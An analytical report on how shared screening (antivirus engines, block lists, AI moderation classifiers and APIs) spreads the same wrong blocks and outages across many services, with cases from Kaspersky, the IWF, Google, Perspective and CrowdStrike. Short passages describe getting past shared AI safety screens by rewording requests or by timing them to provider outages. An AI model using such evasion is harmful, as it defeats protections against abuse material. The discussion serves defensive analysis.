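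Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign. It said that its 2010 test was a one-time experiment with harmless files and that it had made the test public. Two weeks later, when Reuters asked about emails, the company said they might not be genuine.

The attacks are well established because several companies described them independently, but it is not established that Kaspersky was responsible. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to Microsoft's printer incident, and its sources declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Whoever was responsible needed only a way to submit files that antivirus companies would process automatically, not access to the companies' systems.

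### How often verdicts change

An engine's verdict on a file can change from one day to the next, even without an attack. Joyce and colleagues cite an earlier project that measured this by sending the same 14,000 or so files through VirusTotal daily from August 2018 to September 2019. The files were all new Windows programs, and 65 engines examined them. The researchers counted 2.57 million changes of verdict. About two-thirds of these were part of brief reversals, in which an engine changed its verdict and changed it back the next day. Updates to the engines preceded most changes, but in 15% of cases an engine changed its verdict while its version number and update date stayed the same.

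The verdicts from Bitdefender, G DATA, Emsisoft, Ad-Aware, eScan and ESET were nearly identical over time on about 98% of the files. Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee engines formed another group, with nearly identical verdicts on about 97%. Neither figure proves copying, because licensing or a common source of information could also make engines agree.

Researchers who need to label thousands of files often use a threshold, such as "malicious if five engines agree". Requiring more than one detection makes the combined verdict more stable. With a threshold of one detection, 42% of the files studied changed category at least once during the year. With a threshold of two, only 3% did, because the engines' changes tended to cancel out. The share stayed below 10% for every threshold from 2 to 31, then rose to 30% at 40.

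A stable verdict can still be wrong, and wrong verdicts are more likely when engines are related. Suppose a file is labeled malicious when at least five of ten engines flag it, and each engine wrongly flags 2% of clean files. If the engines' errors are independent, fewer than one clean file in a million will be mislabeled. If five of the engines run the same technology and always agree, about one in 50 will be. The six engines in the Bitdefender group could meet a five-engine rule by themselves.

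Engines can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same shortcut, such as treating disguised code as suspicious. The researchers disguised the code of 80 harmless programs with tools that legitimate software makers use to prevent copying and that criminals also use. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least some of these programs, and a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. To keep at least 95% of detections correct on a mix of these programs and disguised malware, the researchers had to require roughly 45 to 55 engines to agree, which left about half of the malware undetected.

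One partial solution is to count related engines only once. *MalDICT* (2023) merged products with publicly known links into a single vote, and found that when five independent products agreed on a file's behaviour or target platform, they were rarely wrong. This works only for links that someone has discovered. Joyce and colleagues found that relationships between engines can change quickly, so they recommend adjusting each engine's weight over time.

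Newer work on Android malware shows that no fixed threshold suits every kind of file. *Maat* (2020) found that the accuracy of common thresholds shifted noticeably within four months. In *AndroTruth* (2025), which collects malware that experts have described in technical reports, more than 42 engines flagged every sample of one family, while no engine flagged some samples of another. A rule requiring five engines would miss those samples, and a new detector trained on the rule's labels would learn to miss them too.

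### How well the industry's remedies worked

The most direct remedy was for companies to check other companies' verdicts before using them. After the attacks of 2012 and 2013, AVG built filters for doctored files and Kaspersky changed its matching software. Security executives told Reuters that by 2015 companies had become less willing to accept a rival's verdict unchecked, and that wrong detections were much less of a problem. The waves of bad samples sent to AVG had stopped in early 2013. But these are the companies' own accounts, and the attackers may have given up.

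In May 2016, VirusTotal began requiring security companies that wanted other engines' results through its automated interface to contribute their own scanners to the public service. New scanners also needed a certification or independent reviews by testers who followed the practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). These rules dealt with companies that took results without contributing, but they did not stop participating companies from copying. They were already in force in 2018 and 2019, when some engines' verdicts changed together.

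AMTSO, founded in 2008 by antivirus companies, testers and researchers, tackled the incentive that Kaspersky had described. It promoted dynamic tests, in which testers run malware on a protected computer to see whether the product stops it, over static tests, in which the product scans a huge folder of files. *Cascading false positives*, a Securelist article by Kaspersky and ESET researchers, endorsed dynamic tests with small sets of properly checked samples. Such tests remove the reward for flagging a clean file just because other products flag it. But ESET had warned that few testers were doing dynamic tests well, and that a good static test was better than a bad dynamic one. No published measurement shows how much copying fell as tests improved.

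Tests of wrong detections give companies a reason to be cautious. The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives runs products on a collection of clean files and publishes the mistakes by name. Its *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) points out that a company can easily score well on malware by using lax rules. The laboratory therefore counts wrong detections even on obscure files. It counts several mistakes on one application as a single false alarm and ignores questionable programs such as tools for cracking software.

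These results also show that products with similar engines can make different mistakes. In AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2015* (2015), Bitdefender had two false alarms and Emsisoft had three. In the laboratory's *False Alarm Test March 2018* (2018), Bitdefender again had two, but Emsisoft had seven. The detection methods and settings that a company adds to an engine evidently matter. Of all the remedies, these tests give buyers the clearest evidence about wrong blocks, but a short list of errors on one collection of files cannot predict how often a product will block a particular customer's software.

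A software maker that believes an engine has wrongly flagged its program can ask the engine's company to review it. The company can examine the actual file, and the complaint isn't always right. G DATA's *Testing with live malware* (2026) describes a customer who reported that G DATA had wrongly flagged some test files that came with a tool for detecting a computer worm. G DATA found that the files could delete a user's directories if run, and it kept its verdict.

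A successful dispute corrects only one company's verdict. If ten engines flag a program, its maker may have to persuade each company separately, and some makers have gone to court instead. According to *Maat*, VirusTotal does not automatically rescan old files, so its stored report may also remain out of date until someone requests a new scan.

### AI classifiers that learn from the same labels

AI developers can copy verdicts on a larger scale when they train a classifier. Suppose a company uses an existing classifier to label a million prompts as safe or unsafe, and that classifier wrongly marks questions about curing meat as dangerous chemistry. A new classifier trained on those labels will probably learn the same mistake, so a deployer that consults both gains little from their agreement. Two developers who train on the same human labels run a similar risk if the labelers shared a misunderstanding.

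General-purpose language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers.

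That 60% does not apply directly to safety classifiers, because when the only verdicts are safe and unsafe, two classifiers that are both wrong about an item always give the same wrong answer. A deployer needs to know how often the second classifier fails on items the first gets wrong. If each fails on 5% of items, both will fail on one item in 400 if their errors are independent, but on one in 20 if the second learned all its errors from the first.

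Scanners that examine different things tend to agree much less. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 entries in a catalogue of skills, which are packages of instructions and files that extend what an AI agent can do. VirusTotal flagged about 8% of the entries, while SkillSpector, a scanner designed for skills, flagged about 49%. At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 entries, but their detections overlapped very little, and the overlap depended on what each scanner inspected. It is unclear from these figures which scanner was right, and a tool that flags half of a catalogue may be wrongly blocking many entries. Still, the results suggest that a deployer who wants a second opinion should choose a tool that examines something different, rather than another brand that examines the same thing.

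Researchers could test whether two AI classifiers share errors by giving them the same prompts and comparing the results, as VirusTotal does with files. They would also need correct answers from people who had not seen either classifier's verdict. Those answers are harder to get for prompts than for malware, because an analyst can run a suspicious program and watch it delete files, but no such test settles whether a prompt is acceptable.

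## Wrong blocks that reach every application at once

When two screening tools make the same errors, they may make no more mistakes in total, but the mistakes affect the same people each time. Suppose the same people use 20 applications, and each application wrongly blocks 1% of them. If each application has its own screen and the errors are independent, about 82% of users (0.99²⁰) are never wrongly blocked. The other 18% are wrongly blocked at least once, but almost nobody is blocked by all 20. If all the applications use one screen with the same settings, only 1% of users are ever wrongly blocked, but all 20 applications block them.

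| Users out of one million | Independent errors | One shared screen |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong block | 818,000 | 990,000 |
| One wrong block | 165,000 | 0 |
| Two or more | 17,000 | 10,000 |
| Blocked everywhere | practically 0 | 10,000 |
| Total wrong blocks | 200,000 | 200,000 |

A deployer that tracks only its own error rate sees 10,000 wrong blocks in either case, so it cannot tell which column applies.

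Real applications usually fall between the columns, because they add their own rules and thresholds to the screening they buy. If half of each application's wrong blocks came from a shared component and the other half were independent, about 10% of users would be wrongly blocked at least once, and 5,000 people would be blocked by every application.

Whether independent errors or a shared screen is worse depends on the kind of harm. Some harms, such as a report to the police, can follow from a single block. Independent errors would expose 182,000 innocent people to that risk, compared with 10,000 under a shared screen. Other harms come from having no alternative. Someone whom one photo editor wrongly rejects can normally use another, but under a shared screen the next editor rejects them too.

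### When a second flag adds nothing

When prohibited material is rare, most flags are wrong, so a second opinion would be valuable. If 0.1% of one million items are prohibited, a classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 950 prohibited items and 9,990 permitted ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

Suppose a second application also flags one of these items. If its classifier is equally good and makes independent errors, it will flag about 903 of the 950 prohibited items and 100 of the 9,990 permitted ones. An item flagged by both applications therefore has about a 90% chance of being prohibited. If the second application uses the same classifier, it flags all 10,940 items again, and the chance is still 9%.

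Five applications that share a screening service may all ban a user because of a single mistake by that service. A reviewer who treats a history of blocks as evidence against the user can weigh those bans properly only if the record shows which service each application used.

### Tests of shared data and shared models

Researchers call reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of the harm it may do to individuals, which they call outcome homogenization. It compares how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance:

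H = (share of people whom all the systems fail) ÷ (the systems' individual failure rates multiplied together)

An H of 1 means that the failures overlap no more than expected by chance. If two applications each wrongly block 1% of users, we would expect both to block 0.01% of users by chance. If they use the same screen, both block the same 1%, so H is 100.

The measure deliberately separates overlap from accuracy, so it can mislead on its own. If the provider in this example halved its error rate to 0.5%, H would rise to 200 even though half as many people would be shut out. Anyone monitoring shared screening therefore also needs the numerator, the share of people whom every application blocks.

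Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether systems that share components fail the same people. In one set of experiments, they trained simple models on different tasks, such as predicting from US census data whether a person had a job or health insurance. They trained some groups of models on the same people's records and others on separate samples of the same data. Across three datasets and four types of model, training on the same records generally made failures overlap more, though in some settings it had no effect or the opposite one. The error rates were nearly identical either way, so ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed the overlap.

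In the census data, failures overlapped more for individuals than for racial groups, where H stayed close to 1. Breaking down results by race, as OpenAI did for its CSAM classifier, can therefore miss people whom every model fails for reasons unrelated to race.

The results for shared foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks, were mixed. In one test, models had to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs failed on the same people most often, though Bommasani and colleagues had expected this of models adapted from CLIP, a shared image model. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the adapted models from picking up quirks of the small celebrity dataset.

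For both images and text, failures also overlapped more when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output than when they retrained the whole model. Two safety classifiers built on the same language model may therefore make fairly different mistakes. But the models in these experiments were small by current standards, and the larger models that Kim, Garg and colleagues compared had strongly correlated errors.

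Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked when a single dataset can produce several models that do not all fail the same person. They distinguish two causes of failure. One is random choices made during training, and retraining with new random choices can help. The other is data that contains nobody like that person, and every model trained on it is likely to fail them.

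The second problem takes more data to fix. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing none of them. To get that chance below 1%, a developer needs to sample about 4,600 people. This is especially concerning for CSAM classifiers because so few organizations can lawfully supply training images. Separate developers who train classifiers on the same organization's case files may miss the same kinds of abuse or wrongly flag the same kinds of innocent photograph.

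### A better algorithm can produce worse decisions

Most theory about monoculture concerns hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even when it is more accurate than the evaluators it replaces.

Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, with chance deciding which firm picks first. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same, more accurate ranking. They showed that, for any level of evaluator accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet if both firms use it, the two people hired are worse on average than if both had used their own evaluators.

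The proof needs two conditions. One is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. A firm picking second would then rather use an independent ranking than take the runner-up from its rival's list. The other is that a firm does better when its rival ranks candidates less accurately, because the rival more often leaves a strong candidate behind. At a certain level of accuracy, using the more accurate algorithm only just makes up for losing the independent ranking. But each firm's rival also picks more accurately, so both firms end up worse off than if neither had used the algorithm.

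This loss depends on firms competing for the same candidates, which doesn't happen in safety screening. Twenty photo editors can all accept the same user, and a more accurate shared screen does reduce total errors. But what suits each firm can still conflict with what suits everyone, in a different way. Suppose the 20 applications replace their independent screens with a shared one that wrongly blocks only 0.5% of users. Every deployer halves its own mistakes, and total wrong blocks fall from 200,000 to 100,000. But the number of people blocked everywhere rises from practically none to 5,000. Each deployer has a good reason to switch, and none of them bears the harm to those 5,000 people.

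### The case that monoculture excludes nobody extra

Raghavan has since co-written a detailed defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It argues that the most common objection, that a shared algorithm shuts more people out, is wrong about hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however many algorithms the employers use, though a shared algorithm can change which ten. A candidate who narrowly loses the first job is at the top of the shared ranking when the next firm hires.

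One objection is that a shared algorithm makes the excluded people more likely to belong to the same social group, since one algorithm is more likely to rank a whole group at the bottom than 90 algorithms are. Hedden and Raghavan answer that varied algorithms can exclude people who aren't at the bottom of any list. Even a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second gets no offer if each firm has a different favourite. If we know nothing about the algorithms, any given group is equally likely to be excluded under either system. A shared algorithm is more dangerous if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group. If none is, a shared algorithm cannot exclude a whole group, though a mixture still could by accident.

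They also doubt that a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless year after year, because a good one would respond to new qualifications and recent performance. Varied algorithms can leave the same person jobless again even after every firm's ranking has completely reversed. Investigators can also trace a bias more easily to a single algorithm than to the interaction of many.

Hedden and Raghavan do accept some objections. In their simulations, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared one algorithm of the same quality, although pooling all the separate estimates into one shared system worked best. They think the strongest objection is that a shared system may stop learning. If a hiring platform underrates someone early and stops showing that person to recruiters, it never collects the evidence that would correct the rating. Safety screening has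 a similar problem. When a classifier automatically blocks a certain kind of harmless picture, nobody learns that the picture was harmless unless a person reviews the block or the user appeals. Twenty different screens would probably let some of those pictures through.

### What changes when places are not scarce

The argument about exclusion depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, varied algorithms would improve a person's chance of getting a job. They dismiss this possibility for hiring because it would mean that varied algorithms created more jobs. They also give an example in which places are unlimited. One actor can win every film award, so if all the juries used the same ranking, fewer actors would probably win anything.

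Safety screening resembles the film awards. An application blocks whatever scores above its threshold, so blocking one harmless photograph does not free a place for another. Varied screens can also accept more people without creating more of anything scarce. Hedden and Raghavan's main defence therefore fails here, and the opening table applies. A shared screen shuts 10,000 people out of every application, while independent screens with the same error rate would do this to almost nobody.

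Hedden and Raghavan suggest that competition would limit the damage in the film example, because viewers would lose interest if every ceremony honoured the same actor. Competition probably helps less in safety screening. A deployer that overrides the common verdict gains one customer if the verdict was wrong, but may host illegal material if it was right, which would worry most deployers far more than losing a customer.

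Their point about finding bias also applies to safety screening. When applications share a single screen, investigators have only one system to test and its provider has only one to repair. How much this helps depends on how quickly someone finds and acknowledges a mistake.

### Wikipedia on the British block list, December 2008

The clearest example of one entry causing trouble across many companies comes from the IWF, which supplied British internet providers with a list of web addresses to block. In early December 2008, someone reported a Wikipedia page that displayed the cover of *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 Scorpions album. The cover shows a naked girl, and the IWF judged it potentially illegal under British law and sentencing guidelines, according to the IWF's own account, reproduced by McIntyre (2009) in *IWF Annual Report*. The IWF added the page to its list on 5 December.

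Customers of most large providers lost access to an encyclopedia article as well as a picture. The IWF's block also unintentionally disrupted editing on Wikipedia. To filter one page, several providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few intermediary computers, so large numbers of people appeared to share the same internet addresses. Wikipedia's administrators could no longer tell vandals from other visitors, so they stopped people without registered accounts from editing across most of the United Kingdom (The Register, 2008). According to a press release that Walsh (2008) circulated for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, the restriction affected tens of thousands of editors.

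The IWF took the page off its list on 9 December, four days after adding it. In a statement published by ISPreview, it said the appeal had confirmed that the image was potentially illegal, but that its board had considered how long the image had existed and how widely available it was. The Register noted that Amazon, among others, had carried the same cover. An analyst who judged the picture alone had missed context that made blocking the page pointless.

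According to EDRi's *Wikipedia filtered by UK ISPs for cover album picture*, the block was more effective at some internet providers than others because they had designed their filtering systems differently. Sharing a list therefore does not guarantee identical outcomes, and the list's provider may not be able to predict how its customers' systems will handle an entry.

### Parents whom Google wrongly flagged

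Wikipedia is famous and newspapers covered its case within days, but individuals have waited much longer than four days. In February 2021, Google disabled the account of a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's genitals for a doctor. Police investigated for nearly ten months and found no crime, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. Police in Houston cleared another father in similar circumstances. EFF, an American digital rights group, reports that Google refused to restore the San Francisco father's account even after he sent it documents from the police.

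Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* made both cases public in August 2022. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that she later said neither man had recovered his account, though one got back some data that Google had given to the police. A mother in Colorado waited four months for her account, which Google restored after the newspaper asked about her. The NZ Herald described another parent who spent more than a month on failed appeals, then got her account back a day after a reporter contacted Google.

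Google told Gizmodo that specialists review flagged content, consult paediatricians about medical images and consider every appeal. But in the two fathers' cases, its human moderators had looked at the photographs and agreed with the algorithm. A reviewer who sees only a picture and the label "suspected abuse" may repeat the classifier's mistake, so human review is not necessarily an independent check.

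We cannot tell from these cases how often such errors happen. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, according to newspaper extracts collected in *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (Tsai, 2023). Even if only 0.1% of those decisions were wrong, 270 people would have wrongly lost their accounts, but nobody outside Google can say whether the true share is higher or lower.

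The cases show what happens when one verdict controls access to many things, although Google made these mistakes while screening its own services, not as an outside provider. The San Francisco father lost his email, contacts, family photographs and phone plan together. A shared screen could cause the same loss across separate companies, and no single company could restore everything. The cases also involve both kinds of harm from the opening example. A single flag led to the police inquiry, while so many services were lost at once because they depended on the same account.

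### Adult performers and the terrorism database

In February 2022, a group of adult performers sued Meta and the companies behind OnlyFans, a subscription site. They alleged that unnamed Meta employees took bribes to put performers who worked with OnlyFans's competitors on Meta's list of dangerous individuals and organisations. According to Law Street Media's *Adult Entertainers Prevail in Biz Conspiracy Case Against Meta Platforms*, they also alleged that Meta shared this information with other platforms through the GIFCT hash database, which led those platforms to demote the performers too.

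If true, this would be the most serious known misuse of a shared safety list. Courthouse News reported that Judge William Alsup refused to dismiss the amended complaint, which let the performers look for evidence. On 23 September 2024 he ruled for Meta without a trial. The performers had "ample opportunity" but "failed to find any proof" that Meta had classified them as terrorists, according to the summary of his order in *Class Action Alleges Meta, OnlyFans ‘Blacklisted’ Certain Adult Performers*.

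The allegation is therefore unproven and should not count as a wrong block, but the case is still evidence of how hard such a claim is to check. Law360's *Dangaard et al v. Instagram, LLC et al* records that in May 2024 the judge questioned Meta's practice of treating its list as a constantly changing "living document" that it did not archive. In his final order, he criticised Meta's "questionable recordkeeping". Without old versions of a list, a person wrongly included and a company wrongly accused would both struggle to prove their case. People outside GIFCT's membership face another difficulty, because they cannot search its database.

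### German text that scored as toxic

A biased classifier wrongly blocks a whole category of people in every application that relies on it. One well-measured example is Perspective, a free Google service that scored how "toxic" a comment was likely to seem to readers. Its users included Reddit, the *New York Times* and *El País*. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective scored German text much higher than text in other languages.

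Among about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, those from Germany, Austria and Switzerland had a median score of 0.075 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.023 for the other countries. In a separate collection of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, the median was 0.132 in German and 0.026 in Italian.

To test whether German speakers were ruder, Nogara and colleagues machine-translated the German vaccine tweets into English and scored them again. The median score fell to 0.012. The translation software probably didn't cause this drop by softening insults, since Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation into English. Italian tweets scored higher when translated into German. Summaries of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, which contain few insults in any language, also scored higher in German.

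More than 10% of the German scores also fell on a handful of exact values, while scores in other languages spread out smoothly. This suggests a fault in the model, but Nogara and colleagues could not find the cause from outside. Neither letters such as "ä" and "ß" nor particular words explained the pattern.

To estimate the effect on users, the researchers took 10,000 of the German tweets and simulated a moderator who removes every tweet scoring above a threshold. At Perspective's recommended threshold of 0.7, the moderator would remove ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. The median increase across all tested thresholds was about 430%. Few tweets score above 0.7, so the tenfold figure probably rests on a small number of them, but the increase appeared over a wide range of thresholds.

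Nogara and colleagues scored their first collection in September 2022 and the others between September and December 2023, and German text scored too high each time. This suggests that the fault lasted at least a year, during which any news site that used the recommended threshold on German comments would have removed too many. A deployer that checked only English comments would have had no reason to suspect the fault.

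Wrong blocks in other languages and dialects have been measured less carefully. According to leaked Meta documents cited in a 2026 EFF article on automated moderation, the company's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This most likely means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, not that the filters deleted 77% of all peaceful Arabic posts. If so, their precision was 23%, which is plausible for a filter that looks for something rare.

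EFF also reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, found that training data in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili was labelled inaccurately, partly because companies had hired too few speakers of those languages. If several developers use the same badly labelled data, a deployer cannot avoid the errors by switching between their classifiers.

### The strongest case for sharing

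Shared wrong blocks are so harmful for the same reason that shared protection is effective. If someone tries to produce an abusive image with 20 AI image generators, and each has its own screen that misses 5% of such requests, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the errors are independent. If all 20 use the same screen, the chance is 5%. Variety among screens helps anyone who needs only one application to accept a request, including both abusers and innocent users who have been wrongly blocked elsewhere.

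The benefit is larger when the alternative is no screening at all, as it is for many small deployers. If one of the 20 generators has no protection, abusers will find it and get the image there, however careful the other 19 are. A free shared screen protects the generators that abusers would otherwise move to. For content as harmful as CSAM, this is a strong argument for accepting some concentration. The argument is much weaker for rude comments, where a miss does little damage and a wrong block silences someone.

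The 5% figure holds only if the person makes one request and gives up. A persistent abuser can keep rewording the request until it passes, and a wording that defeats a shared screen works on all 20 generators. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a similar worry in hiring, where a single test gives applicants one target to study. Sharing is therefore more useful against people who try several applications than against those willing to study the screen.

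The other main advantage of sharing is that one correction can fix every application. The IWF had to remove only one page from its list, whereas a software maker has to dispute wrong antivirus verdicts with each company separately. If Google had corrected Perspective's German scores, every customer would have benefited without doing anything. Shared errors may also be easier to notice, because complaints from 20 applications would all be about the same mistake instead of being scattered across different ones.

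But the provider can see that pattern in complaints only if deployers pass them on, and users who get no explanation may not know that a provider is involved. Without those complaints, someone has to look for the error. Nogara and colleagues could do so because anyone could send text to Perspective and compare the scores. Outsiders can't test what a CSAM classifier misses in this way, because possessing the images they would need is illegal. If the provider allows it, they can still test for wrong blocks by sending lawful photographs, including family pictures like those that led to two fathers losing their accounts.

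## Outages, faulty updates and withdrawn services

The wrong blocks described so far came from services that were running. A shared service can also stop returning verdicts, return different ones after an update, or shut down permanently. Each problem calls for different precautions. For example, a backup provider helps during an outage, but a deployer that doesn't know its provider has changed a classifier has no reason to switch to the backup.

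### When AI screening stops

At 16:31 UTC on 27 October 2026, Cloudflare began investigating intermittent failures in unsafe-topic detection, part of its AI Security for Apps. Three minutes later it was working on a fix, according to Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026). In neither notice did Cloudflare give an expected end time or say whether prompts that missed the check had been let through or blocked, which a deployer would most need to know.

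OpenAI's moderation endpoint has had longer disruptions. It returned more errors than usual for about 36 hours on 1 and 2 November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025). On 23 April 2026 it produced errors and delays for about 73 minutes, and OpenAI had to add capacity, according to *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026) by the outage-tracking site Pingoru. In both cases the service was unreliable rather than completely down, and OpenAI's notices did not give the share of requests that failed.

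The effect on users depends on whether each application fails open or fails closed. Suppose an application receives a million requests a day, 0.1% of them prohibited, and its screening provider is available 99.9% of the time. The provider is down for about 8.8 hours a year (0.001 × 8,760), during which about 365,000 requests arrive. If the application fails open, about 365 prohibited requests go through. If it fails closed, it turns away about 364,600 permitted ones.

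Both numbers are small compared with the errors a classifier makes when it is working normally. A classifier that catches 95% of prohibited requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would miss about 18,000 requests over the same year and wrongly block 3.6 million. But the estimate for failing open assumes that abusers send requests at their usual rate during an outage. Providers announce outages on public status pages, so someone whose requests keep getting blocked can wait for an outage and then try every application that uses the provider.

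Cloudflare's AI Gateway passes applications' requests on to AI models. For 21 minutes on 26 May 2026, it did not correctly scan some prompts for confidential data, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026). On 1 May, a change to its validation rules may have caused it to reject legitimate requests during a ten-hour period, according to Pingoru's *Incorrect rejection of 400 errors for AI Gateway* (2026).

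A deployer can respond to an outage differently for each kind of content. It has good reason to fail closed on image uploads that might be CSAM and to fail open on comments that might be rude. It can also hold uploads in a queue until screening returns, or switch to a small classifier on its own machines. Hash matching is the easiest kind of screening to keep running during an outage, because a deployer with its own copy of the hash list can keep using it and will miss only the newest entries.

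### What a second provider adds

A deployer can also send its requests to a second provider when the first one fails. If each is available 99.9% of the time and their outages are independent, both will be down together for 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, or about 32 seconds. With only one provider, the deployer and that provider's other customers would have no screening for about 8.8 hours a year.

The gain disappears quickly if the two providers depend on the same cloud company or call the same hosted model. The table assumes that part of each provider's 8.8 hours comes from such a common cause and that the rest is independent.

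| Share of downtime with a common cause | Time per year when both are down |
|---|---|
| None | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 53 minutes |
| 50% | 4.4 hours |
| All | 8.8 hours |

Even a 1% overlap makes joint downtime about eleven times longer. The table also leaves out the extra load on the backup. If the first provider fails and thousands of deployers switch to the same backup within a minute, the load may make the backup fail too.

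Customers may not know when two services can fail from the same cause. In June 2025, a Cloudflare storage service failed because part of it ran on another company's cloud, which had an outage that day. Several other Cloudflare products failed as a result. Cloudflare (2025) accepted responsibility for choosing to rely on that cloud. A deployer using Cloudflare as a backup for a provider on the same cloud could have lost both. Cisco's *Network Connectivity Issue in eu-central-1* (2026) reports that AI Defense, Cisco's service for screening AI applications, had network trouble in one European cloud region on 7 May 2026. Cisco applied a fix within three hours. If the fault was in the region itself, a backup in the same region would not have helped.

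A single fault does less harm when it stops both the AI model and its screening, since there are then no new outputs to screen. OpenAI's moderation endpoint and its image generator both had errors for about 48 minutes in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025). In March 2026 the moderation endpoint had trouble alongside most of OpenAI's other services, according to Pingoru's *API Error Rates* (2026). But a deployer may have arranged a backup for the model and not for the screening. Its application would then keep producing unchecked text and images with another company's model.

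### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike has published an unusually full account of its faulty update of 19 July 2024. Its security product, Falcon, runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single error can crash the whole computer. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released new versions of the software first to its own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent out small files of detection rules to keep up with new attacks, but it did not release these in stages.

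The fault dated from February 2024, when a new version of Falcon introduced a template for rules about how Windows programs exchange data. As CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains, the template defined 21 fields, but the code that filled them supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's tests didn't reveal the mismatch because the test rules had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value. The first four rules that CrowdStrike released to customers, in March and April, also had a wildcard there and worked normally.

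On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a real comparison in field 21. An automatic validator had passed the file because it relied on the same 21-field definition. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a twenty-first value, went past the end of the list into invalid memory, and crashed Windows. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned* pointed out that CrowdStrike had trusted the validator instead of testing the new rules on real machines.

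CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it reached about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike reveals what went wrong*. Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. About 99% of Falcon installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release. Delta Air Lines later sued CrowdStrike over its losses.

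An update from the antivirus company McAfee had done similar damage in April 2010. It mislabelled svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as a virus. Computers running a common version of Windows XP lost their network connections or kept restarting, and technicians had to repair many of them in person. McAfee's update wrongly blocked a safe file, whereas CrowdStrike's rules crashed computers without giving any verdict. Either company would probably have found its error by first installing the update on a few ordinary computers.

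### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike has since added a safeguard at almost every step where the fault got through. Its root cause analysis and CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describe these changes:

- The company's build tools check that each template receives as many values as it defines.
- Falcon confirms that a value exists before trying to read it.
- Tests cover every field with something other than a wildcard, and CrowdStrike tests each new rule, not only each new template.
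- New rules go to a small group of machines first and then to larger groups, or rings, with a pause at each stage to look for problems.
- Customers can set different schedules for test computers and critical ones, or keep machines on a fixed version of the rules, which CrowdStrike calls content pinning.
- Falcon detects when a computer is crashing repeatedly and switches it to a safe mode.

Microsoft's Quick Machine Recovery feature detects widespread startup failures and downloads a repair, which would replace much of the work technicians did by hand in 2024. But it is off in the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows 11 until an administrator enables it. Microsoft also requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor them, as SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reported.

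A third change lets security products work outside the kernel, where a failure is less likely to crash the whole computer. Microsoft announced a private preview in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) and made the platform generally available on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, Falcon will support it in the first quarter of 2027. Some of the original risk will remain, however, because CrowdStrike describes the platform as an addition to its protection inside the kernel, and argued in 2025 that it still needed kernel access because attackers operate there too.

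For AI screening, staged release is the most useful of these measures because it can limit the damage from a fault that nobody foresaw. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release also delays protection against new attacks, most of all for customers in the last stage.

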